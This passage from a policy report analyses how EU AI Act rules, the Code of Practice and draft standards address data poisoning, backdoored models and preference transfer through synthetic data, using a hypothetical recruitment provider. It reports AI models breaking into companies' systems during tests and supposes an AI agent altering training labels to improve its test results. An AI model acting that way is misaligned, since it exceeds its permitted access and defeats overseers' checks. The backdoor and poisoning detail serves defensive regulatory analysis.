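This could help Kandidat avoid the third case. Trait transfer is more likely between models from the same family, so Kandidat could check whether its base model and the model that writes its interviews share a family, and choose an interview writer from another family if they do. That would reduce the risk but not remove it, because Draganov and colleagues passed preferences between models from different families.

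The developer does not have to disclose other facts that affect trait transfer, such as what proportion of the data is synthetic or what instructions the other model received. In the animal experiments, those instructions were the source of the preference. The section on synthetic data also excludes the use of AI to clean or enrich data, for example by writing descriptions of images, even though a model may then learn from those descriptions. AI-written web pages that a crawler collects count as scraped data, and the developer may not know that a model wrote them.

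Few developers had published a summary of their training content by early 2026. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for these summaries in January and found four, plus a Microsoft document that resembled one. They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, could not yet enforce the duty to publish, and older models have until August 2027 to comply. Some of these companies may have published summaries since.

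Blankvoort and colleagues scored each of the five documents on up to 242 points. The summary for the Swiss Apertus models got 92.9% for transparency, while Microsoft's document for Phi-4 got 33.3% overall and less than 9% for its section on synthetic and other data. These scores measure how well a developer filled in the template, so a developer could get full marks for a dataset that contained planted text.

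A model's history can also be hard to follow across summaries. The summary for Bielik, a Polish model, describes it as a fine-tuned version of a Mistral model. A developer that modifies an existing model has to describe only the data it added, so a reader would need Mistral's summary to learn about the original data. Blankvoort and colleagues could not find one.

### Models with systemic risk

The strictest duties apply only to providers of models with systemic risk. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the drafters of the Code of Practice's safety chapter write that they assumed there would be only about 5 to 15 such providers.

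*Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires these providers to evaluate their models, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, "including their sources", report serious incidents, and ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

The duty to consider the sources of risk is broad enough to include training data, but the cybersecurity duty is less clear. The European Commission's *Recital 115*, which explains the cybersecurity duty, lists leaks, theft, unauthorised access and attempts to get around safety measures. It suggests securing datasets as one way to protect a model but does not mention poisoning, though *Recital 76*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives data poisoning as an example of an attack on an AI system.

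The legislators were probably thinking mainly of someone stealing a powerful model. Securing stored datasets would not keep out planted web pages.

### Training data in the Code of Practice

Article 55 leaves the details to the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which has a chapter on safety and security. The Code is voluntary. Developers that sign it can rely on it to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is available, although following it is not conclusive proof. Others must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

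In this chapter, "Signatories will" introduces a commitment, while "such as" and "e.g." introduce examples that a signatory can ignore if it has a suitable alternative. Most of the chapter's content on training data is in the examples.

Measure 3.1 commits signatories to gathering general information about each systemic risk. One suggested method is "reviews of training data (e.g. for indications of data poisoning or tampering)". A signatory could rely on web searches and expert interviews instead.

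Measure 5.1 commits signatories to appropriate safety mitigations, such as filtering and cleaning training data, the first example it lists. This includes data "that might result in undesirable model propensities". The measure does not depend on there being an attacker, so it fits accidental trait transfer much better than Article 15(5) does, but filtering is a weak defence against trait transfer.

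The firmest commitment is in Appendix 4.4, on insider threats. Signatories must reduce "the risk of sabotage to model training and use", and the listed method is "checking training data for indications of tampering". The objective is binding, but signatories can replace the check with another measure that achieves it if they justify the change in their report to the AI Office.

Samwald and colleagues define insiders to include AI models and systems as well as people. This is clearer than the GDPR and Article 15(5), which leave doubt about an AI agent that alters training data. But the definition refers to "hostile operations", so it may not cover an agent that changes inconvenient data only to get better test results. The background checks in the same appendix apply to people who could gain access to an unreleased model's weights, but not to someone who can edit only the training data.

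Planted web pages do not fit well under this commitment. The commitment as a whole concerns unauthorised releases, unauthorised access and theft, but the person who plants the pages is not an insider and never enters the developer's systems. A search for tampering might still find the pages, but a developer could reasonably look only for changes made after it collected the data.

The security commitment also exempts any model that is less capable than at least one open-weight model. This makes sense for theft, since a thief could download the better model instead, but less sense for sabotage, because a backdoor in the weaker model could do just as much harm to the companies that use it.

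The chapter does not mention backdoors. Signatories must run open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour and use methods that make it harder for a model to deceive its testers. Such tests might find a backdoor, but a signatory could meet both requirements without searching for a trigger.

The European Commission says most of the relevant developers have signed the Code. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI among the American signatories, and reports that xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta is not on that list. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* names the French company Mistral AI as a signatory.

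The chapter does not seem to have changed since July 2025. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from October, analyses one of the chapter's commitments in terms that match the original text, which is good but indirect evidence that the text is the same. Dealing with trait transfer may not require a revision, because signatories have promised to evaluate their models with methods that are at least "state-of-the-art". As researchers develop better tests for hidden traits, the AI Office could argue that signatories must adopt them.

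### Testing what a model tends to do

The Code uses "propensities" to mean what a model tends to do, as distinct from what it can do. Its list of propensities that could contribute to systemic risk includes discriminatory bias and misalignment with human intent. Signatories must give the AI Office a specification of how they intend a model to operate, including the principles it should follow and the topics on which it should refuse instructions. An evaluator could compare the model's behaviour with this specification, which would be close to a test of behavioural integrity.

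Testing propensities has a big advantage over rules on data, because it does not matter how the model acquired a trait. Asking the finished model about its favourite animal would reveal a preference for wolves that it had learned from lists of numbers.

A weak preference takes more work to find. Suppose a tester shows a model pairs of CVs that are identical except for a career break, and the model picks the unbroken career 55% of the time instead of 50%. For an 80% chance of detecting this, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the tester needs about

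n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 784

pairs. The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen error rates, 0.25 is the variance of an even choice between two options, and 0.05 is the size of the preference. A developer could easily run that many comparisons.

The hard part is thinking to test for career breaks. A tester who checked 1,000 possible preferences this way would get about 50 false alarms from a model that had none of them. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but require more pairs. The developer of a general-purpose model also has little reason to test how it treats parents returning to work. Kandidat has much more reason to do so, but no duties under the Code.

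Backdoors are far harder to find this way. If one CV in a million contains the trigger, there is about a 0.16% chance that any of the 1,568 CVs in this test contains it. Even a test with a million CVs would have only a 63% chance of including the trigger, and an attacker could choose a rarer one.

The Code may also not require a test for something like career breaks. Signatories evaluate models to assess systemic risks, and must assess "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects", which leaves them some choice. The four risks every signatory must consider are help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, loss of human control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. If synthetic data made a model more likely to resist shutdown, that would clearly matter for loss of control.

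Hiring bias would probably not qualify as a systemic risk, because such a risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and a small, outdated model could have the same preference for unbroken careers. The argument for including it is that hundreds of recruitment tools might use the same model, and that Samwald and colleagues list risks to non-discrimination among those that signatories should draw on when they look for other systemic risks.

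Another rule could let a model with a hidden trait avoid independent evaluation. Signatories normally have to involve independent evaluators, who should also receive relevant training data where appropriate. They can skip this for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on suitable benchmarks, and there must be no known difference that would materially increase the risk. Hu and colleagues' poisoned models scored almost the same as clean ones on standard tests. A developer could therefore train a new model on an older model's output and qualify for the exception without finding out what other traits the new model had picked up.

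### What reaches Kandidat

A company that builds on a model is entitled to less information about the training data than the authorities are. The European Commission's *Annex XII* gives the company a right to information on the "type and provenance of data and curation methodologies", but not on the developer's measures for detecting unsuitable sources.

| Information about training data | Authorities, on request | Kandidat | The public |
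| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Type and provenance | Yes | Yes | Main sources only |
| Cleaning and filtering | Yes | Yes | Only steps to respect copyright opt-outs and remove illegal content |
| Amount | Number of data points | Not listed | A choice of three broad ranges for each main type of data |
| Checks for unsuitable sources | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |
| Models that wrote synthetic data | Only as part of provenance | Only as part of provenance | Names of general-purpose models on the market, and some information about others |
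| Required for exempt open-weight models | No | No | Yes |

Kandidat could ask for more under Article 53 itself. The information the developer provides must enable companies that build on the model to understand its limitations and comply with their own duties under the Act. Since Kandidat will have to take measures against model poisoning, it could argue that it needs to know how the developer checked for poisoned data. But the article also protects trade secrets, so the developer might offer only a general description of its filters. The written agreement that Article 25 requires between them could specify how much the developer must disclose, if Kandidat has enough bargaining power.

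If Kandidat's open-weight model is exempt, Kandidat may get only the public summary, but it does have the weights. It can test the model as much as it likes and try methods that examine the weights directly, as Amjith and colleagues did to identify hidden traits. A company that can only send questions to a model on the developer's servers cannot examine its weights.

None of these documents would reveal the backdoor in Kandidat's second case if someone added it after the developer had released the model. The developer's summary could be complete and accurate without mentioning the poisoned data, which was never part of the developer's training set. The person who uploaded the altered copy would probably have no duty to publish a summary, because adding a backdoor takes far too little computing power to make someone the provider of the modified model.

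The Code's security measures would not help, because a signatory must maintain them only until it makes the weights public. If a developer finds a backdoor after that, it can remove the model from its website and warn users, but it cannot delete the copies that other companies have downloaded.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains that the office can request documents, access models to evaluate them and order corrective measures. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Lawfare adds that the office can commission independent evaluations with access to source code.

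The power to request documents matters most for training data, because the Annex XI documentation otherwise stays with the developer. When the AI Office supervises the public summaries, it will not check whether a developer used particular content, so it is unlikely to find planted documents this way.

The Commission has concentrated on other problems so far. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported in August that the Commission had sent requests to more than 30 companies, its first regulatory move under the Act. The requests followed several incidents in which AI models hacked into other organisations' systems. OpenAI and Anthropic had already briefed the Commission about their incidents, according to a news report on the website of Euronext, the stock exchange operator. Some of Anthropic's Claude models had broken into three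 companies' systems during cybersecurity tests.

The Commission later sent both companies further questions, as *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported on 24 November. The Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor. The reported questions did not cover training data.

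Under the Code, a signatory's reports on a serious incident must eventually include a root cause analysis that covers the factors contributing to the model's outputs. If training had made a model behave recklessly, a thorough analysis would have to examine the data or rewards responsible. The initial report, due within two to fifteen days depending on the harm, can omit this analysis. A developer that discovers poisoned data before the data causes serious harm has no serious incident to report, although it may have to update the safety report it gave the AI Office.

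Uuk also describes an open letter in which three organisations, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers call for full enforcement. They argue that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify those declarations. This would be especially difficult for training data, because a developer can describe its filters honestly without knowing what got past them, whereas the AI Office can test a model's behaviour itself.

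## Technical standards, published and in draft

The AI Act does not define an "error" in training data or explain when measures against poisoning are "appropriate", so companies will look to technical standards. At the end of 2026, only one standard, on quality management, has legal effect under the Act. The standards on cybersecurity, datasets and risk management matter much more for poisoning and trait transfer, but they are still drafts.

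The numbers of finished European standards begin with EN, and those of drafts begin with prEN. The international organisations ISO and IEC publish their own standards, which CEN and CENELEC sometimes adopt.

### How a draft gets legal effect

JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, writes the standards for the AI Act. National standards bodies comment on each draft in a public enquiry and later hold a formal vote. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it then assesses the finished standard and, if satisfied, publishes the reference in the Official Journal. Publication creates the presumption of conformity. Annex ZA of each standard lists the parts of the Act that the standard aims to cover.

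The Commission told the Ombudsman that seven of its officials were observing the committee's work. They advise on the law and comment on drafts, but they cannot vote and do not write the standards. The Commission checks that a standard matches the Act's requirements, but considers it has no power to interfere with the technical content beyond that. The European Parliament or a member state can object to a published reference to a standard, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference.

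This procedure is likely to reproduce the Act's gaps in the standards. Article 15(5) probably does not cover accidental trait transfer, so the Commission would have little reason to reject a cybersecurity standard that omitted it. The committee could go further than the Act, but the Commission describes standardisation as "market driven and consensus-based", and companies have little incentive to agree to extra duties.

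### The cybersecurity draft

The draft that deals most directly with poisoning is prEN 18282, published as CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). It sets cybersecurity requirements for high-risk AI systems in support of Article 15(5). The public sample ends partway through the definitions and gives only the headings of the later clauses, which show what topics the draft covers but not how strict its requirements are.

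A provider that follows the draft first describes its system and the circumstances of its use, identifies vulnerabilities and threats, and decides which risks are relevant. It then selects measures, tests them and documents the results.

Clause 10.1 covers data poisoning and clause 10.2 covers model poisoning. Each has five parts, one for each verb in Article 15(5): prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control. The Act lists these verbs only once, for all kinds of attack together. The draft is more demanding, at least in its structure, because Kandidat would have to consider separately how to repair a model after data poisoning and what to do if the downloaded base model had a backdoor.

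The draft also defines some of the verbs in Article 15(5). Detection can rely on the data, on the system's behaviour or on departures from expected operation, and it can take place during training or after the system goes on sale. This breadth helps because reading the data would not reveal the backdoor in Kandidat's base model. A "control" limits or contains the consequences of an attack over time, which supports reading "control for" as a duty to limit damage.

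The definitions in the public sample run roughly in alphabetical order, but there is no entry for "backdoor" between "availability" and "circumstances". None of the sample's headings mentions synthetic data or provenance, although the clauses on prevention may cover where data comes from.

### What a poisoning test could prove

Clause 11.4, "Poisoning resistance testing", takes up less than a page, since the next clause, on adversarial testing, starts on the same page. The adversarial testing clause has separate parts on choosing the attacks, designing the test and deciding how much the attacker knows.

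The heading does not reveal what kind of test the draft has in mind. One possibility is for a provider to plant harmless poison in its own data and see whether its defences catch it. Suppose Kandidat hid 250 marked pages among its career-advice pages, and its filters removed all of them. If the marked pages were a random sample of the attacker's pages, Kandidat could conclude with 95% confidence that the filters miss at most

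1 − 0.05^(1/250) ≈ 0.012

or 1.2% of such pages. That sounds good, but at this rate an attacker who planted 25,000 pages could get about 300 through, more than Souly and colleagues needed for their gibberish backdoor. The figure also would not apply to other kinds of poison, such as the hidden preferences that Draganov and colleagues' filters mostly missed.

This kind of test would not detect the backdoor in Kandidat's second case, because Kandidat never sees the base model's training data. It would have to search the finished model for triggers instead. The acceptance criteria in Clause 11.9 will matter a great deal, because if a model could pass by scoring well on ordinary tasks, the poisoned models of Hu and colleagues would pass too.

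### Who counts as an attacker

The definition of cybersecurity in prEN 18282 refers to "malicious third parties", a phrase CEN-CENELEC took from Recital 76. The draft's introduction uses the broader phrase from Article 15(5), "unauthorised third parties". A researcher who planted pages to demonstrate a weakness would be unauthorised but arguably not malicious. A standard cannot narrow the Act, but a provider that relied on the definition might plan for fewer kinds of attacker than the Act requires.

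The definition of an "attack" is much broader, covering any attempt to alter, steal, disable or gain unauthorised access to an asset, and does not mention third parties. The definition of data poisoning builds on the definition of an attack, so an engineer who secretly changes recruiters' verdicts is carrying out a data poisoning attack under the draft, even though the definition of cybersecurity seems to leave insiders out.

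The draft may therefore deal with Kandidat's fourth case better than Article 15(5) does, since the provider would plan its measures around the definition of the specific attack. The outcome is less clear if an AI agent changes the verdicts to get better test results, because the agent alters an asset but a company might not think of its own software as an attacker.

### Poisoning at run time

CEN-CENELEC's draft definition of data poisoning includes the poisoning of data "used during inference or retrieval processes". The AI Act's phrase "training data set" does not clearly cover inference, the stage at which a trained model produces its outputs, so the draft partly closes the gap that Alparslan's experiment exposed. Under the draft definition, both a false row in a table of past applicants and a propaganda page written for chatbots to find when they search the web would count as data poisoning.

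The draft is inconsistent about what counts as data poisoning. Its scope repeats the Act's narrower description, in which data poisoning means manipulating the training dataset. The draft also defines indirect prompt injection separately, as an attack that hides instructions in material the system later reads. But a page that falsely praises a certificate contains no instructions, so only the broad definition of data poisoning would cover it.

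CEN-CENELEC adapted its definition of data poisoning from ISO/IEC 27090, an international AI security standard that was still a draft when prEN 18282 cited it in May 2026. The international version refers to an attacker who manipulates data "to affect" a system's behaviour, while the European version says "affecting", which shifts the emphasis from the attacker's aim to the result. Read literally, the European wording could exclude failed attempts, although the definition of detection expressly includes them. Both versions require an attacker, so neither covers a trait passed on by accident. ISO/IEC 27090 has no legal effect under the AI Act, but its wording could gain some through prEN 18282.

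### Two meanings of integrity

prEN 18282 defines integrity as the "property of accuracy and completeness", a phrase from the general information security standard ISO/IEC 27000. This definition works well for records, because the file stops being accurate when the engineer changes a verdict. The draft treats an event that compromises the integrity of a system or its assets as a cybersecurity incident.

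The concept of integrity works less well for a model's behaviour. Kandidat's synthetic interviews can be complete and exactly match what the other model wrote, yet still pass on a preference for unbroken careers. The backdoored base model's file has lost its integrity if an impostor altered the weights after their release, but not if someone poisoned the original developer's training data.

A regulator could argue that the definition also applies to the whole system, and that a system with a hidden preference is no longer accurate. But accuracy is hard to establish for a ranking with no correct answer.

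### Alternatives and exceptions

Under Principle 2 in the introduction to prEN 18282, the draft cybersecurity standard does not replace requirements on other subjects, such as data governance. This is a normal division of work between standards, but it means a provider cannot expect prEN 18282 to cover every problem in its data.

Because some security techniques are immature, Principle 3 lets the provider use an alternative when a technique is "not reasonably attainable" and justify the choice in its technical documentation. This is sensible for backdoors, because no current method reliably finds every trigger and a standard that required one specific search would soon be out of date.

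The weakness of Principle 3 is that it does not expressly require the alternative to be equally effective. Kandidat could decide that searching for triggers was too expensive and rely on the base model's good reputation instead. Because Kandidat assesses its own system, the product might go on sale before anyone outside the company reads that justification. Under Principle 4, the draft does not guarantee protection against all attacks, so a backdoor found later would not prove that the provider had ignored the standard.

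CEN-CENELEC's catalogue entry *prEN 18282* (2026) shows that the public enquiry ran from 15 May to 14 July 2026 and lists the formal vote as a later step. Kandidat can use the draft as guidance, but gets no presumption of conformity until the standard is final and the Official Journal has published its reference.

### The dataset standard

A separate standard, prEN 18284, will deal with datasets. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI*, it covers design choices, data collection and preparation. The standard will define ways to measure characteristics "such as representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness". It applies to any data, so it does not exclude synthetic data.

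This standard is further behind. *Artificial Intelligence*, the project page of the German standards body DIN, gives a start date of September 2024 and in August 2026 listed no draft for public enquiry. The best evidence of the standard's contents is therefore a working outline from June 2025, which Davenport (2025) presented in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* as convenor of the group writing the standard.

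That version had a clause on "Poisoned data" and another on "Poisoned annotations", meaning labels that someone has tampered with. The second clause describes Kandidat's fourth case almost exactly, because the recruiters' verdicts are labels on the CVs. Both headings have a cross-reference to cybersecurity beside them. The dataset standard seems to have left most of the detail on poisoning to the cybersecurity standard.

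Other clauses in the outline could help Kandidat trace a problem. They cover the governance, release, maintenance and retirement of datasets, and would be natural places to require a record of where data came from. With such records, a provider could work out which version of the interviews it had used and which model wrote them. The outline does not mention synthetic data. The committee also chose not to standardise Article 10(5), the only paragraph of Article 10 that mentioned synthetic data, because it gave providers a conditional permission and required nothing.

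### Why trait transfer can fall between the drafts

The dataset standard refers to the cybersecurity standard, which has a full clause on data poisoning. This division is reasonable for ordinary poisoning, but accidental trait transfer does not fit it, because there is no attacker to guard against under the cybersecurity standard and possibly no fault to find under the dataset standard.

Kandidat's synthetic interviews could do well on all four characteristics in the scope of prEN 18284 and still contain the preference for unbroken careers. They are relevant, because they resemble real job interviews. They can represent every age group and occupation the system will deal with, and have no missing answers. Correctness is an awkward criterion for conversations between fictional people, but the interviews can follow the instructions and contain no false statements about real jobs.

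Correctness could be defined more broadly, so that data is correct only if training on it produces the intended behaviour. The interviews would fail under that definition. Kandidat would then have to train a trial model to assess its dataset, which is a good idea but much more work than measuring missing values or mislabelled records. Nothing in the published scope suggests such a test.

A hidden preference is a flaw, but the clause on "model flaws" in prEN 18282 seems to be about someone taking advantage of a flaw. The draft's introduction lists the "exploitation of model flaws" as a threat, and the matching test in clause 11.7 also concerns exploitation. This supports the way Schnitzer and colleagues read the same phrase in the Act.

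A third standard, on bias, is more likely to help. Davenport outlined it at the same time as the dataset standard. It covered bias in AI systems as well as in datasets, and included a clause on reducing the impact of bias from raw data. Under such a standard, Kandidat could test the finished system for unfair treatment of parents returning to work, whatever the origin of the preference. But the standard would not help with a trait unrelated to discrimination, such as a tendency to reward one style of writing.

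The dataset outline also required particular attention to the "semantic independence" of testing data, which suggests that test examples should differ from training examples in meaning as well as wording. This could matter for synthetic data. If the same model wrote Kandidat's training interviews, test interviews and model scores, a system that had picked up the preference would do well on the test. An independent set of interviews, scored by people, would give Kandidat a better chance of noticing the preference.

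Neither the cybersecurity standard nor the dataset standard seems to cover trait transfer, except where it causes bias. This is more certain for the cybersecurity standard, whose definitions require an attacker. The dataset standard could have changed substantially since June 2025. A short clause on checking what a model learns from synthetic data would close much of the gap.

### Risk management as a catch-all

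The draft risk management standard, prEN 18228, is the best candidate to cover the risks that the other standards miss. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout a system's life, whether or not they come from attacks or faults in the data. Like prEN 18282, it went out for enquiry in May 2026.

The draft distinguishes a hazard, a risk scenario, a hazardous situation and the resulting harm. Kandidat could describe its third case in these terms. The hazard is a preference in the model that wrote the interviews. The risk scenario is that fine-tuning passes this preference on to Kandidat's system. The hazardous situation arises when an employer uses that system to rank a parent returning to work, and the harm is that the parent loses a fair chance at the job.

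Once Kandidat has written this risk down, the process is useful because it requires Kandidat to estimate the risk, plan tests, choose measures and check whether they worked. The draft also requires a provider to collect and review information after the sale, so complaints from rejected applicants could lead Kandidat back to the interviews.

The process depends on Kandidat thinking of the hazard. An annex gives examples of hazards and the harms they can cause. A small provider may well start from those examples, so it matters whether they include hidden effects of synthetic data.

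The provider also decides how much risk is acceptable. The draft requires objective criteria for this but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Suppose 100,000 people a year apply through Kandidat's system, 8% of them have had a career break, and the preference costs one in fifty of those an interview. That makes

100,000 × 0.08 / 50 = 160

people a year. Kandidat would have to judge these 160 lost interviews against its own criteria, which should take account of fundamental rights. Another provider could follow the same standard and set a stricter limit. The estimate is also difficult to make before the sale, because researchers have not measured how often a weak, accidental trait passes on.

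Providers could also try to avoid their obligations by citing a note in the draft, which explains that the "state of the art" does not necessarily include "the latest scientific research still in an experimental stage". Kandidat might argue that research on trait transfer is still at that stage. The argument has some merit for defences that work only in small experiments or require the developer to know the trait already. It is a weak excuse for not looking for transferred traits, since comparing two CVs that differ only in a career break requires no new technology. The note defines what counts as established technical capability and does not exempt a provider from considering a known hazard.

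### The first standard with legal effect

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced in July that the first standard supporting the AI Act was available. EN 18286 deals with quality management, the procedures and responsibilities a provider uses to make sure its systems comply. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026), it became applicable on 14 October, after the Official Journal published the Commission's decision on it. A provider that follows EN 18286 can therefore rely on a presumption of conformity for the quality management requirements it covers. This should not extend to the requirements on data or cybersecurity, which have their own standards.

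CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the enquiry draft from October 2025, shows the likely approach, although the published text may differ. Its data management clause requires procedures for collecting, labelling, storing, filtering and deleting data, among other steps, but does not mention poisoning or synthetic data. A company could meet the clause with a well-documented filtering procedure even if the filter was bad at finding planted text.

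The draft defines quality as meeting regulatory requirements. According to a note, this excludes customers' expectations, which the general quality standard ISO 9001 includes. An employer would expect a recruitment system to have no hidden preferences, but under this definition a hidden preference is a quality problem only if a rule already prohibits it. The standard therefore cannot fill a gap in the Act by itself.

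The clause on suppliers is more useful for the second case. The draft requires a provider to set criteria for choosing suppliers, including their history of reliability, and to decide how to verify the components and data they supply. It also recommends that the provider tell suppliers what it expects on known vulnerabilities and on secure design, for which the draft refers to prEN 18282. Kandidat would have a reason to get the model from its original developer rather than an unknown uploader.

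The value of these checks depends on the requirements Kandidat sets. If it asks for a model that writes fluent German and ranks test CVs sensibly, a backdoored model can meet the specification. The clause also covers training data from a supplier, so Kandidat could require the seller of synthetic interviews to identify the model that wrote them and disclose the instructions it was given, but the draft does not call for this.

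The draft's rules on versions also address provenance, recommending that each version of a system be linked to the versions of its models and to other relevant information, including datasets. If Kandidat found a backdoor, it could use these links to identify which products contained the affected model, but they would help less with a fault that nobody had noticed.

One recommendation in the draft is especially relevant to Kandidat. It suggests that providers consider consulting people whose fundamental rights a system could affect. In its recruitment example, the draft calls consulting workers and their representatives "essential" for knowing which impacts to investigate. A preference is easy to test for once somebody has thought of it, and a representative of working parents would be quite likely to ask about career breaks. However, the same sentence says only that providers "should consider"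 consultation, so a provider can follow the standard without consulting anyone.

### ETSI and the international standards

ETSI, the third European standards organisation, has published an AI security standard, EN 304 223. SIST's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026), the Slovenian edition, has only 16 pages and describes its contents as baseline requirements for AI models and systems. Being a finished European standard does not give EN 304 223 the same legal effect as EN 18286. The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for the AI Act standards, and ETSI's standard creates no presumption of conformity under the Act unless the Official Journal publishes its reference for that purpose.

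AI News reports that the standard gives explicit security responsibilities to "data custodians", who control permissions and the integrity of data. In Kandidat's fourth case, a custodian could limit who can edit the verdicts. Organisations must also consider attacks specific to AI, such as membership inference and model obfuscation, when they design a system. A custodian must match the use of a system to the sensitivity of its training data, which protects confidentiality but would not stop harmless-looking interviews from passing on a trait.

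The ISO/IEC 5259 series covers data quality for machine learning. Its first four parts date from 2024, and Part 1 is an introduction. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-2* (2024) describes Part 2 as a data quality model with measures. According to CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-3* (2024), Part 3 contains requirements for managing data quality but no detailed process, methods or metrics. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-4* (2024) presents Part 4 as a framework for preparing training and evaluation data, including labels.

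These standards could help Kandidat organise its checks and notice careless labelling. Their stated subject is data quality, so they are less obviously relevant to hidden effects on a model. CEN and CENELEC have begun adopting the series as European standards. Parts 2 to 4 reached the enquiry stage in November 2024, and the enquiry on Part 1 ran from January to April 2025, according to CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-1* (2025). Adoption alone would not create a presumption of conformity. Nor would CEN-CENELEC's *Data governance and quality for AI within the European context* (2024), a technical report, which informs companies without setting requirements.

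### The standards applied to Kandidat

The entries for drafts in the table below depend on their current definitions, scopes and outlines, and may change before publication.

| Standard | 1. Planted web pages | 2. Backdoored base model | 3. Trait in synthetic interviews | 4. Altered verdicts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| prEN 18282, cybersecurity (draft) | Yes, as data poisoning | Yes, as model poisoning | Probably not, without an attacker | Yes for the engineer; doubtful for an AI agent |
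| prEN 18284, datasets (draft) | Mainly by reference to cybersecurity | Unlikely, since Kandidat has only the weights | Only on a broad view of correctness | Yes, as incorrect or poisoned labels |
| Bias standard (draft) | Only if the effect is discriminatory | Only if the effect is discriminatory | Yes, if tests include career breaks | Only if the effect is discriminatory |
| prEN 18228, risk management (draft) | If Kandidat identifies the risk | If Kandidat identifies the risk | If Kandidat identifies the risk | If Kandidat identifies the risk |
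| EN 18286, quality management (legal effect since October 2026) | General data procedures | Supplier and acceptance checks | Supplier checks, if Kandidat asks the right questions | General data procedures |
| ETSI EN 304 223, AI security (published) | Possibly, when planning for attacks | Possibly, when planning for attacks | Unlikely | Yes, through control of data permissions |
| ISO/IEC 5259, data quality (published) | Only if the pages count as poor data | Unlikely | Unlikely | Yes, as poor labels |

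### Access to the drafting process

Outsiders find it difficult to check whether a draft covers a particular problem. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) says that all ongoing projects are confidential and refers readers to their national standards bodies for details. A researcher who works on trait transfer can comment during a public enquiry, but by then the committee has settled the structure and most of the definitions.

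Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman about this in July 2025. It argued that a few large companies dominate the work. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants declare their clients, and open up minutes and working documents. The group had asked the Commission for some of these documents in May, and the Commission replied in August that it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations and did not receive the minutes directly.

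The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, responded to the complaint in April 2026 by asking for a meeting to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to require more transparency from the standards organisations (Anjinho, 2026). In her decision of 25 November, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026), she found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them. She nevertheless encouraged the Commission to press the standards organisations to be more open, and suggested ways to do so.

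The decision does not require CEN or CENELEC to publish anything. More openness would be particularly useful for the dataset standard, because there may still be time to add a test for hidden effects of synthetic data. In a 2025 presentation, Davenport asked for more input on dataset governance and invited people to send him suggestions and papers.

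## How conformity assessment is carried out

Kandidat assesses its own system, so the effect of the data and cybersecurity rules depends heavily on what Kandidat decides to test. A notified body takes part only for some biometric systems and many AI systems inside regulated products.

### Who checks what

Article 43 of the AI Act sets the procedure for each type of high-risk system. Most stand-alone systems, including those for recruitment, education and credit scoring, go through internal control under Annex VI. Kandidat must verify that its quality management system complies with the Act, that its technical documentation shows that the AI system meets the requirements, and that its design process and monitoring match that documentation. It then signs an EU declaration of conformity. Kandidat can hire an outside tester, but the tester would have no official role.

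Providers of biometric systems, such as facial or emotion recognition, can choose internal control if they have fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Common specifications are technical rules that the Commission can adopt when suitable standards are missing.

| System | Who assesses it | Procedure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recruitment, education, credit scoring and most other stand-alone systems | The provider | Annex VI |
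| Biometric systems that fully follow harmonised standards or common specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses | Annex VI or VII |
| Other biometric systems | Normally a notified body | Annex VII |
| AI in medical devices, lifts and some other regulated products | Usually a notified body | The product law's own procedure, plus parts of Annex VII |

The Commission can move recruitment tools to Annex VII without a new law. Before doing so, it must consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

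A provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". The Act's definition excludes changes that the provider planned for in its original assessment. If Kandidat had planned from the start to fine-tune its system every month on new synthetic interviews, a later batch could pass on a new trait without triggering a new assessment.

### Embedded systems after the 2026 amendments

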